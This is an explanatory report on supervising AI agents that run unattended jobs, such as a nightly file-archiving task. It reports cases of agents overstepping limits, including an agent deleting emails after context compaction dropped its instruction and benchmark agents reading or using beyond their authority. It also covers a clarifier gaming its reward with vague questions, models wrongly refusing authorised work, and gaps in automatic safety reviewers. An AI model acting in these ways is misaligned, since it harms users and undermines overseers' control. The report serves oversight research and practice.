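Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch an agent doing customer service. After each of the agent's tool calls, this "clarifier" either stays silent or writes a question for the customer. The researchers know what the simulated customer really wants, and the training uses that knowledge as follows:

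1. Stop a conversation partway through and have a language model calculate how likely the true goal is, given everything so far.
2. Let the clarifier propose several questions, and have the simulated customer answer each one.
3. Calculate the likelihood of the true goal again with each question and answer added.
4. Reward each question by the increase. Staying silent earns zero.
5. Adjust the clarifier so that it becomes more likely to ask the questions that beat the group's average.

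The reward is a difference between logarithms of probabilities, averaged over the tokens (words or parts of words) that describe the goal:

reward = average log-probability after the answer − average log-probability before

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. Before the agent asks anything, the average log-probability per token is −3.26. Asking whether she still wants the grey sneakers only makes her repeat herself, and the average falls to −3.32, which gives a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay reveals the gift card and raises the average to −2.62, which nearly doubles the probability per token and gives a reward of 0.65.

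Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five different agents and report that it raised their average success rate by 3.7 percentage points, from 23.6% to 27.3%. Their figures for the individual agents average 27.0%, a gain of 3.4 points. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, while an untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 and slightly lowered the success rate.

The gain is small partly because even full instructions helped little. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions and 18% when the customer explained everything at the start. With the clarifier it reached 17.8%, so the questions provided nearly all the benefit of full instructions. The agent failed the remaining tasks for other reasons.

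In early trials, the clarifier learned to ask, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulated customer responded by revealing the next part of its goal, so the vague question earned a high reward. The researchers switched to a stricter customer that answered such questions with "No, that's all."

The clarifier can also ask its question too late, because it acts only after a tool call. One customer wanted a better cabin on a flight for "up to $600". The agent bought the upgrade, and then the clarifier asked whether the limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. In the shared drive example, the agent would move the brochures before the clarifier asked about them.

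#### Rewarding the reply

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a model to answer questions, some of which are ambiguous. Their method, CIGAsk, uses separate rewards for asking good clarifying questions and for asking them at the right time. In their example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" without giving the year, and the table lists it for both 2018 and 2019.

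The reward for asking well also starts from a likelihood. When the model asks something and the simulated user replies, an unchanging copy of the model calculates the likelihood of the correct final answer twice, with the reply in the conversation and with the reply deleted:

information gain = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | reply deleted)

When asked "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request, and the model wrongly answered 131,028. The user answered a more specific question, "Which period are you asking about?", with "December 31, 2019", and the model then gave the correct answer, 73,260.

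The reward for timing depends on labels that say whether each question is ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns points for a correct final answer. Li and colleagues calculate the likelihoods with a fixed copy of the model, because a model that scores its own questions changes the scale as it learns. When they let the model score its own questions, its overall answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 out of 1.

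They removed each reward in turn and tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 financial questions:

| Training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the reward for asking well | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Without the reward for timing | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The timing reward made the biggest difference to whether the model noticed that something was missing. Before training, a version of the model that chose when to ask for clarification asked on 32.9% of ambiguous questions and 41.0% of clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

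Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same mix, the trained model's 26% rate of asking on clear questions means that about three in five of its clarifying questions were needless, although Li and colleagues describe it as asking selectively. This hardly matters in a chat, but if the same proportion of an agent's questions in the manager's morning message were needless, she would soon start skimming it.

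CIGAsk has not been shown to work for agents that change files, since the model only answers questions and a wrong answer does no damage. It was tested on models of up to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The timing reward also requires someone to label the training questions as clear or ambiguous.

Both methods also train with simulated users who know what they want and answer at once. The manager may not know whether the designers reuse old brochures, and she may guess or take nine hours to answer. A model trained only on reliable answers is not trained to recognize when to doubt an answer or whom else to ask. Deng and colleagues list handling noisy and incomplete answers as future work.

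### What happens with real users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on how people used Claude Code, mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. It measures work in turns, which last from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September and more than 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat, so overnight runs were very rare in this data.

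People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions probably liked the tool from the start. Stepping in also requires someone to be watching, so the finding is little reassurance about jobs that run unattended at night.

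Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were:

| Reason Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
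| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

When people interrupted Claude, their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of these interruptions probably filled gaps that Claude should have asked about, while others may have corrected ordinary mistakes. The published categories don't separate the two.

The estimate that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible comes from a different sample, nearly a million individual tool calls by customers' own agents, so it can't be combined with the Claude Code figures to work out how often Claude asks before doing something permanent. Claude made the classifications in both samples, and the researchers couldn't check the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. Claude also couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

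Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. The study counts the questions Claude asked but not the gaps Claude failed to ask about, so it doesn't measure what HiL-Bench calls recall.

The manager can get a rough estimate of how often the agent notices gaps in the rules for her own drive. She could copy a few folders to a test area and include ten groups of files that her rules don't settle, such as brochures that the designers reuse and a contract named like a holiday photo, with each group large enough to reach her threshold for a question. She could add ten groups that the rules clearly cover, then have the agent run its job there. If it asks about six of the uncertain groups and one of the clear ones, she knows that it misses a good share of gaps but asks few unnecessary questions. Ten groups give only a crude estimate, and they can contain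 only gaps she has thought of, but she can use the four it missed to decide which sentences to add to the instruction.

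## Checking plans and actions before they take effect

An agent that fails to ask about four uncertain groups of files out of ten will move some of them without telling anyone it had a choice. The manager can still catch the mistake at a *checkpoint*, where a person or program reviews a plan or action before work continues. Reviewing early in a job takes little effort, but the reviewer sees only what the agent intends to do. A checkpoint just before a file moves lets the reviewer see exactly what is about to happen, but there may be 200 of these a night.

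### Restating the instruction

The agent can start by telling the manager how it interprets her instruction, which is a good way to catch ambiguity. If she had typed only "clear old files" and the agent had replied that it would permanently delete everything unopened for a year, she would have stopped it within seconds.

She should ask the agent for decisions about real files, such as three it would move, three it would leave and the one it found hardest to place. If it says "I would move the brochures in Samples," she can easily disagree. Having the agent repeat her instruction in her own words is much less useful, because "I will archive old files and leave templates alone" is no clearer about those brochures than her instruction was.

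An accurate restatement repeats any mistake in the instruction itself. The person who gave the instruction will also approve a restatement that omits a fact she has forgotten, because nothing in it will remind her.

### Reviewing the plan

A plan adds the method and the order of the steps. The agent might propose to list the files that nobody has opened or edited for 12 months, take the exempt ones off the list, copy the rest to the Archive disk, check the copies and then delete the originals. The manager could notice if the plan didn't have the agent consult the lawyers' list, or had it delete the originals before checking the copies.

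People seem to read plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. A rejection suggests that the user had an opinion about the plan, though not necessarily that the plan contained an error, since the user may have preferred another approach.

However, an agent can still get a file path wrong while carrying out a correct, approved plan. Suppose it leaves the year out of the destination folder. The 2023 and 2024 versions of "budget.xlsx" then go to the same place, and the second overwrites the first. The manager couldn't have caught this by reading the plan, which correctly said that the files would go to the Archive disk.

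Developers who use agents often overlook the difference between an agent's plan and its actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent work. At least five treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One of them read the plan and didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the result.

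Some developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, or trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One gave two agents the same task and felt safer if they agreed. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The interviews don't show how often the shortcuts fail. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most participants gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so their habits may not carry over to a job that runs all night.

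#### When a reasonable process hides an error

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how well people find such errors. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent works in a web browser while the user can edit its plan and inspect a record of its steps.

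In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study asked people to judge finished answers using different summaries. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. However, each type of summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

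For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared the new display with the old one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra judgements came from correct answers that they no longer rejected. When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

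With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It is still a reason not to judge a display by how confident it makes people feel. The list of assumptions seems worth having anyway, because an entry like "I treated Samples as finished work" gives the manager something specific to check.

### Previewing the effects

A preview run, which works out an action's effects before any become final, would reveal the missing year in the path. The archive program could list the current location and destination of every file it is about to move, without moving any. Two files with the same destination would then be easy to spot, and the program could flag them automatically.

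The program that will carry out the move should produce the list. If the agent writes it, the list shows only what the agent expects to happen, and an agent that misunderstands its own command will probably describe the effects wrongly too.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a command that looks the same whether or not it is dangerous. Programmers use it to remove temporary files and rebuild their software. A file in the project determines what the command removes, so it deletes only temporary files in one folder but the source code and its history in another.

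Their system, Caper, previews such commands as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there, with the network switched off, and records the effects.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords the command read.
4. A separate language model compares the report with what the user asked for.
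5. Caper keeps the result if the model approves. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. They also varied what the reviewing model received:

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
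|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a report of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, a difference of about four tasks. But with observation, the reviewer stopped blocking harmless work. This is a great advantage, because if a reviewer blocks three out of five harmless commands, the manager will find very little done by morning.

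On 682 more varied tasks from another benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with the best of six existing systems. One of the six showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relied on the agent to undo anything bad. With that system, 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm, slightly more than the 19.7% without any approval. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

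The same problem limits previews. An email sent during a preview is really sent, so Caper switches off the network. A preview can also go out of date. If the manager approves a list at 6 p.m. and a designer opens one of the files at 8, the program should check the dates again before it moves anything at midnight. The list also can't show whether somebody will need a file in the spring.

### A small first batch

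Some effects show up only when the agent carries out the work. The manager could let the agent move 20 files of different types from different folders, then open an archived layout to see whether its images moved with it, and wait a day or two for complaints.

Checking a batch of 20 will usually miss a rare mistake, as would checking a random sample of that size. It will also miss a mistake that causes trouble only later, such as archiving a template that nobody needs until the spring.

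A small first batch takes effect, unlike a preview, so it is suitable only where someone can undo it. Sending a badly worded email to 20 clients first does less harm than sending it to 2,000, but those 20 clients have still received it.

### Approving single actions

The manager could also approve each action just before it happens. If the agent asks to move a signed contract, she can refuse, even if she missed the problem at every earlier checkpoint. But at five seconds per file, approving 200 moves takes 17 minutes a night, or about $28 at the earlier illustrative rate of $100 an hour. She also sees only one file per request, so she may not notice that two budgets are going to the same place.

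She is also unlikely to read the 200th request as carefully as the first, a decline in attention called *approval fatigue*. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

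Anthropic tested more directly whether people pay attention to permission requests, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

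The automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. Adding these testers to the reviewer would therefore have stopped almost no additional commands. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

The artificial setting probably made people less careful than usual. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't hurt their own projects, and they had a paid session to finish. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study was measuring. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the automatic reviewer as part of Claude Code, and in the same article it advertises that business customers who use it produce about 25% more code submissions.

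Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

A tired approver gets more chances to catch a misread instruction than the testers had. If the agent asks to move 20 wrong files in a night and the manager has a 5% chance of catching each one, she has a 64% chance of catching at least one, if her decisions are independent. They probably aren't, because someone who approves the first file without thinking will do the same with the next 19. A misplaced brochure is also harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command.

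A reviewer who pays attention may still be unsure whether an action is authorised. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks were authorised. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and for 28 of the changes there was no clear majority for yes or no. The manager knows her own wishes better than these raters could, but she would be in their position if a colleague had written the instruction.

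### Automatic review

Anthropic's automatic reviewer is called auto mode. In the version Anthropic described in March, edits inside the project folder and actions that only read information go ahead without review. For most other actions, a classifier, which is a second language model, decides whether to allow or block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, because they might contain planted instructions.

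One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the manager's original instruction. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are versions of a project that programmers keep side by side). The agent found the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The classifier is designed to block this because the request is vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

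The classifier works in two stages. A fast check blocks anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the first blocked. Together they blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, but they let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

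In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier wrongly allowed an action, it had detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite shared history, which the user never mentioned. So automatic review is weakest when the instruction is unclear, which is also when the agent is most likely to go wrong. Clearer wording from the manager therefore helps both the agent and the reviewer.

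*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode in April on requests whose target or scope was deliberately ambiguous. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed most of the dangerous actions, and many of them never reached its classifier because the agent made the change by editing a project file. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on one set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, so the current version may do better.

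A reviewer can also be too strict. *Bounded Loops* (2026) defines two error rates for any such gate:

false-accept rate = share of bad work that the gate passes

false-reject rate = share of good work that the gate refuses

Anyone who reports how often a gate wrongly accepts actions should also report how often it wrongly refuses them, because a gate that refuses everything makes no false accepts but is useless. The 89% from the tester study is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no matching figure for safe commands in that study. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether models go ahead with an action or hold back. In it, leading models wrongly refused authorised work 471 times and wrongly went ahead 15 times. The worst failures involved a real risk that other evidence had already ruled out. For example, the manager's agent might leave every file with "contract" in its name on the drive,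 including blank forms that she has already told it to move.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm. The figures fit the tester study but don't show that auto mode caused the difference. Even so, Claude Code's terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

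### How often to check

The nightly job also needs checks after the first week, because new errors can arise when staff create folders or change how they work. Suppose a check costs *c* and the manager does one every *k* nights. On average, λ new errors appear per night, and each one costs *w* per night until she finds it. An error starts, on average, halfway between two checks, so it lasts an average of *k*/2 nights.

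cost per night = c/k + λ · w · k/2

The first term is the cost of checking, which falls as she waits longer. The second is the cost of undetected errors, which rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

best k = √(2c / (λ · w))

These values are illustrative. A check costs $10 for six minutes of her time, a new error appears on average once every 50 nights (λ = 0.02), and the loss from 20 misplaced files is $100 a night, as before. The best interval between checks is √10 nights, or about three, at a cost of $6.33 a night.

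| Nights between checks | Checking | Undetected errors | Total per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 3 | $3.33 | $3.00 | $6.33 |
| 7 | $1.43 | $7.00 | $8.43 |
| 30 | $0.33 | $30.00 | $30.33 |

Checking every Monday costs only $2.10 a night more than the best schedule. If she is more likely to remember a weekly check than one every third night, she should choose Monday. A bad guess about the error rate also does limited damage, because the best interval depends on the square root of that rate. If errors were four times as common as she thinks, the best interval would only halve.

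#### When a check misses the error

The formula assumes that she catches every error she checks for. If she catches an error only with probability *q*, it takes 1/*q* checks on average to find it. The first comes after *k*/2 nights and each later one after another *k*, so the average delay becomes

k/2 + k(1/q − 1) = k(1/q − 1/2)

At *q* = 0.25, an error lasts 3.5 times as long as the interval between checks. Even with nightly checks, the total cost is then $17 a night, $10 for her time and $7 for errors. Checking less often costs more.

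She would do better to check more carefully and less often. If spending $20 per check let her catch every error, she could check every four nights for $9 a night. She could even spend $72, or 43 minutes of work, on a thorough check every eight nights and pay no more than she would for skimming a report every morning.

The formula assumes that new errors appear independently, at a steady rate, and rarely enough that two seldom overlap. It doesn't cover a misreading that was there from the start, so she still needs to check after the first night. For a job that runs once a night, it also understates the delay by half a night, because an error affects a full night's run even if she finds it the next morning. Correcting for this adds $1 a night to the cost of every schedule but doesn't change the best interval.

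The nightly loss also has to stay constant, which is reasonable for files in a permanent archive but not for a recycle bin that empties after 30 nights. With weekly checks at *q* = 0.25, an error has a 32% chance of surviving four checks, and after that the loss jumps. Finally, each check has to be a fresh chance to catch the error. If the manager doesn't know that designers reuse brochures, she will miss that mistake however often she checks.

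#### Checks within a long run

Late checks slow down a long run because the agent has to repeat work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants typically went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from there.

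The researchers turned this into a model that works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that minimise the expected time:

expected time = time to check + expected time to find and redo any error + expected time for the remaining steps

The model places checks closer together where the agent is less reliable. In a five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance for each of the others. A user who has confirmed the first step should check after steps two, three and five. Engineers use similar models to decide how often to inspect railway tracks.

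Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Each supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end. The checks along the way cut the average time from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, or by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

Most of the saving came from early errors, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. They saved about 2% for errors in the middle of a task and added 4.5% for late errors. All the comparisons seem to involve tasks with a planted error. This favours checking, because checks can only waste time when the agent makes no mistakes. At the researchers' assumed accuracy of 87.5% per step, the agent would complete about a third of eight-step shopping tasks without a mistake.

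The study also measured only time, and none of the simulated agent's actions were permanent. The researchers recommend a mandatory check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Their finding about early errors suggests that the manager should check soon after the agent starts a long reorganisation, before it renames folders and updates links based on an early mistake.

### More approvals or better-placed checks

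The best argument for human approval is that people know things no reviewer can find in the files. The manager, for example, may remember that a client wants an old brochure reprinted next month. People can also say what they consented to, the question Anthropic's classifier most often got wrong. Anthropic writes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

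Approval before the action is also the only human check that could have helped at PocketOS. Even an hourly check would only have revealed that the database was gone. The square-root formula is for losses that build up gradually and shouldn't be used for actions like deleting a database.

The argument for fewer checks is that careful review is scarce. Most of the testers approved even a clearly dangerous command, so people who must approve every action will mostly just approve them. Requiring approval for everything may even do harm if the approver takes less care elsewhere because somebody has "approved" every action. Users also look for ways around the requirement. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

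None of these studies tested a compromise in which a person reviews the plan and the few actions that can't be undone, while software screens everything else. The evidence for it is indirect. People reject plans far more often than single requests, their attention fades as requests accumulate, and they add little to an automatic reviewer when the danger is obvious from the command. Someone who sees two requests a week will probably read them better than someone who sees 200 a night, but a tester study with rare requests and real consequences would be much better evidence.

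If the archive program also refuses to overwrite files, no single move on the shared drive is worth interrupting the manager for, so she can avoid most approvals. She can review the agent's example decisions and its plan before the first run, read one preview list grouped by folder, and look at the first 20 files moved. After that, she can carefully check a sample each Monday. The agent should need her approval only to go beyond its instruction, for example to work in a new folder.

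If the archive fills up and the firm wants the agent to delete files, a check on Monday will be too late. The program should instead hold each batch of deletions until the reviewer has approved a list of the files, which should be short enough for her to read.

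## Keeping a standing instruction valid, and stopping or undoing work

By the end of February, the manager's Monday checks have found nothing wrong for weeks, and she rarely thinks about the nightly job. She hasn't changed her instruction, but it can still fail, either because the text no longer reaches the model or because the office has changed since she wrote it.

### When a summary leaves the instruction out

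A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The instruction, the agent's earlier steps and every list of files it has read take up space there. When the window is nearly full, the harness typically has a model summarise the earlier text and replaces that text with the summary, a step called *compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps of the session.

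Suppose the agent reads the names of 60,000 files in one night. Partway through, the harness replaces the agent's history with a summary: the agent is moving files that haven't been opened for 12 months from Projects and Marketing to the Archive disk, and has moved 90 so far. The summary is accurate and gives the agent enough to carry on, but it omits the exemption for templates, so the agent archives the next old template it finds.

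Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. Her agent, built with the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw and running on a Mac mini, had worked well for weeks in a small test inbox. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but in her real inbox it began deleting emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechRadar reports that it deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

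According to Yue, the agent lost her original instruction in the real inbox, apparently because the larger inbox filled the context window and the summary left the instruction out. If so, better wording wouldn't have solved the problem, because "Confirm before acting" is already short and hard to misread, and a clearer instruction in the same place could have been lost the same way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled an experiment on the incident. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until they said so. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it. The agent then received a scripted prompt to go on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

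The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%), and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). In the researchers' published example, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. An agent with only this summary could reasonably take "continue" as permission to delete.

Emphasising a limit helps a little. In a separate test on long sessions, one of the better summarisers kept a plainly stated limit 24% of the time, and 38% of the time when the words "This is an important constraint" came first. Adding that the limit applied for the rest of the session didn't help further.

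Session length matters more. In the same kind of session, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as sessions grew longer. This may be why Yue saw no problem in weeks of testing, since a small inbox may never fill the context window and trigger a summary. The manager's test area has the same weakness if it holds only a few folders, so she should run at least one test with as many files as the real drive has.

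In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) looked more closely at the cause by giving agents running seven different models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. The agents did other work and then got a request that would break the rule. None broke it while they could see the full history. After the history was summarised, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Among 81 summarised runs that Chen checked separately, agents broke the rule in 40% of those where the summary omitted the rule and in none of those where the summary kept it.

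The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Agents running GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs after a summary by GLM-5.1 and in 53% after one by DeepSeek-V4. Each group had only 15 runs. A manager choosing a product might therefore learn more from how it summarises than from which model carries out the tasks.

Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often follow without any instruction. Most of the manager's rules are specific to her office. However, Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. In a separate test with a limit of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%, so the 30% isn't an estimate for ordinary products.

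### When the instruction survives but no longer fits

An agent can also follow an instruction exactly after the instruction has become wrong. Suppose the firm's IT contractor sets the Archive disk to erase anything that has been there for 90 days. The agent still moves old files to the archive, as the manager instructed, but each file will now be erased 90 days later. She chose the archive because it made mistakes easy to undo, and nobody told her that this had changed.

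A permission can stay in force after the reason for it has passed. In January she gave the agent access to the Accounts folder for one evening so it could list the largest files there. Nobody withdrew the access, and it did no harm until March, when the agent was short of its target and looked for more old files.

The agent can also apply a stored preference to a new case it doesn't fit. The manager once told it that the brochures in Marketing/Samples were finished work. A designer now creates a folder called Projects/Samples and fills it with paper textures that the firm scanned two years ago and is about to use. The files count as old under the manager's rules. The agent would normally ask about a folder like this, but its notes already contain an answer about "Samples", so it moves the files. The agent saves her answers under her rule for questions, so such notes will accumulate.

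Ding and colleagues, whose survey of always-on agents appeared in the first section, propose six questions to ask about anything an agent stores. Here they are for the note about brochures, with illustrative answers:

| Property | Question | Answer for this note |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who permits it to influence an action? | The manager |
| Scope | For which users, tasks and period may the agent use it? | The nightly job, in Marketing/Samples, until 31 March |
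| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace or lock it? | Only the manager can replace it |
| Provenance | What source, date and changes produced it? | Her reply on 12 January to a question about 20 brochures |
| Recoverability | Can someone reverse what the agent did because of it? | Yes, the log lists those files |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A policy that the agent may act on |

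A note that reads only "Samples are finished work" answers none of these questions. If the second row had been filled in, the agent would have had to ask about Projects/Samples. According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly represent only the content of a record. Authority was the least studied property, covered by 72 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed.

Correcting a note can be harder than writing it. If the manager withdraws her answer about the brochures, the agent may delete the original note but still have a summary that repeats it. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion should reach every copy and summary derived from the record. A simple precaution is to keep all the answers in one file that the agent rereads each night, and to forbid the agent to store the answers anywhere else.

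### Overstepping a limit that still applies

An agent can also go beyond its authority during a single session, without losing any text or meeting any change in circumstances. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, describe the limits of a task as a boundary with four parts:

B = (D, T, S, H)

*D* is the data the agent may access, *T* the tools it may use, *S* the objective it may pursue (which they call scope) and *H* how long it may continue. They count a run as drift if the agent takes at least one action that crosses the boundary in pursuit of the user's goal, without an attacker's prompting. In one of their examples, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record the agent needs. The agent also reads the customer's private history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

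The last column shows where in a run each kind of drift was most common. The examples are for the shared drive.

| Part of the boundary | Example of drift | Most common point in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads staff emails to find out whether anyone still uses the brochures | 20% to 50% of the way through |
| Tools | Uses an administrator's program to enlarge the Archive disk | After 70% |
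| Objective | Renames folders to make them tidier | 60% to 80% |
| Time | Reaches the target, then schedules another run for April | 60% to 80% |

The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and tempting shortcuts outside the boundary. Cao and colleagues collected 25,207 trajectories across 13 models and three ways of organising the agent. The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. The model that drifted least, in 3% of runs, completed only 27% of the tasks, so its low drift rate is not a good reason to choose it.

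Drift was usually avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without crossing the boundary on 86.18% of the tasks analysed. Drift also tended to recur on the same tasks, as in the AuthorizationBench tests. For the three models that drifted most, tasks that produced drift at least once did so in 83% to 86% of runs on average.

These rates come from a stress test and don't measure how often agents drift in ordinary work. The researchers kept a task only if two trial models, given four runs each, gave in to its temptation at least twice in total. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest drift rate of all 13, possibly in part because the selection favoured temptations that worked on it. A person audited 20 of the tasks and found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. The boundary also rests partly on unwritten professional norms, which people can disagree about.

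All the tasks took place in a single session, so the benchmark doesn't show what happens to permissions and stored notes over months, but its timing results are still useful to the manager. Reading too much is the most common kind of drift and leaves no trace on the drive, so the log should record what the agent reads as well as what it moves. Drift towards new objectives comes later, which is a reason to have the archive program itself check whether 500 GB is free and end the run when it is.

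Making the agent plan first and then carry out the plan was not a good remedy for drift. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it cut drift from 61% of runs to 8%, but the success rate among runs without drift fell from 94% to 23%.

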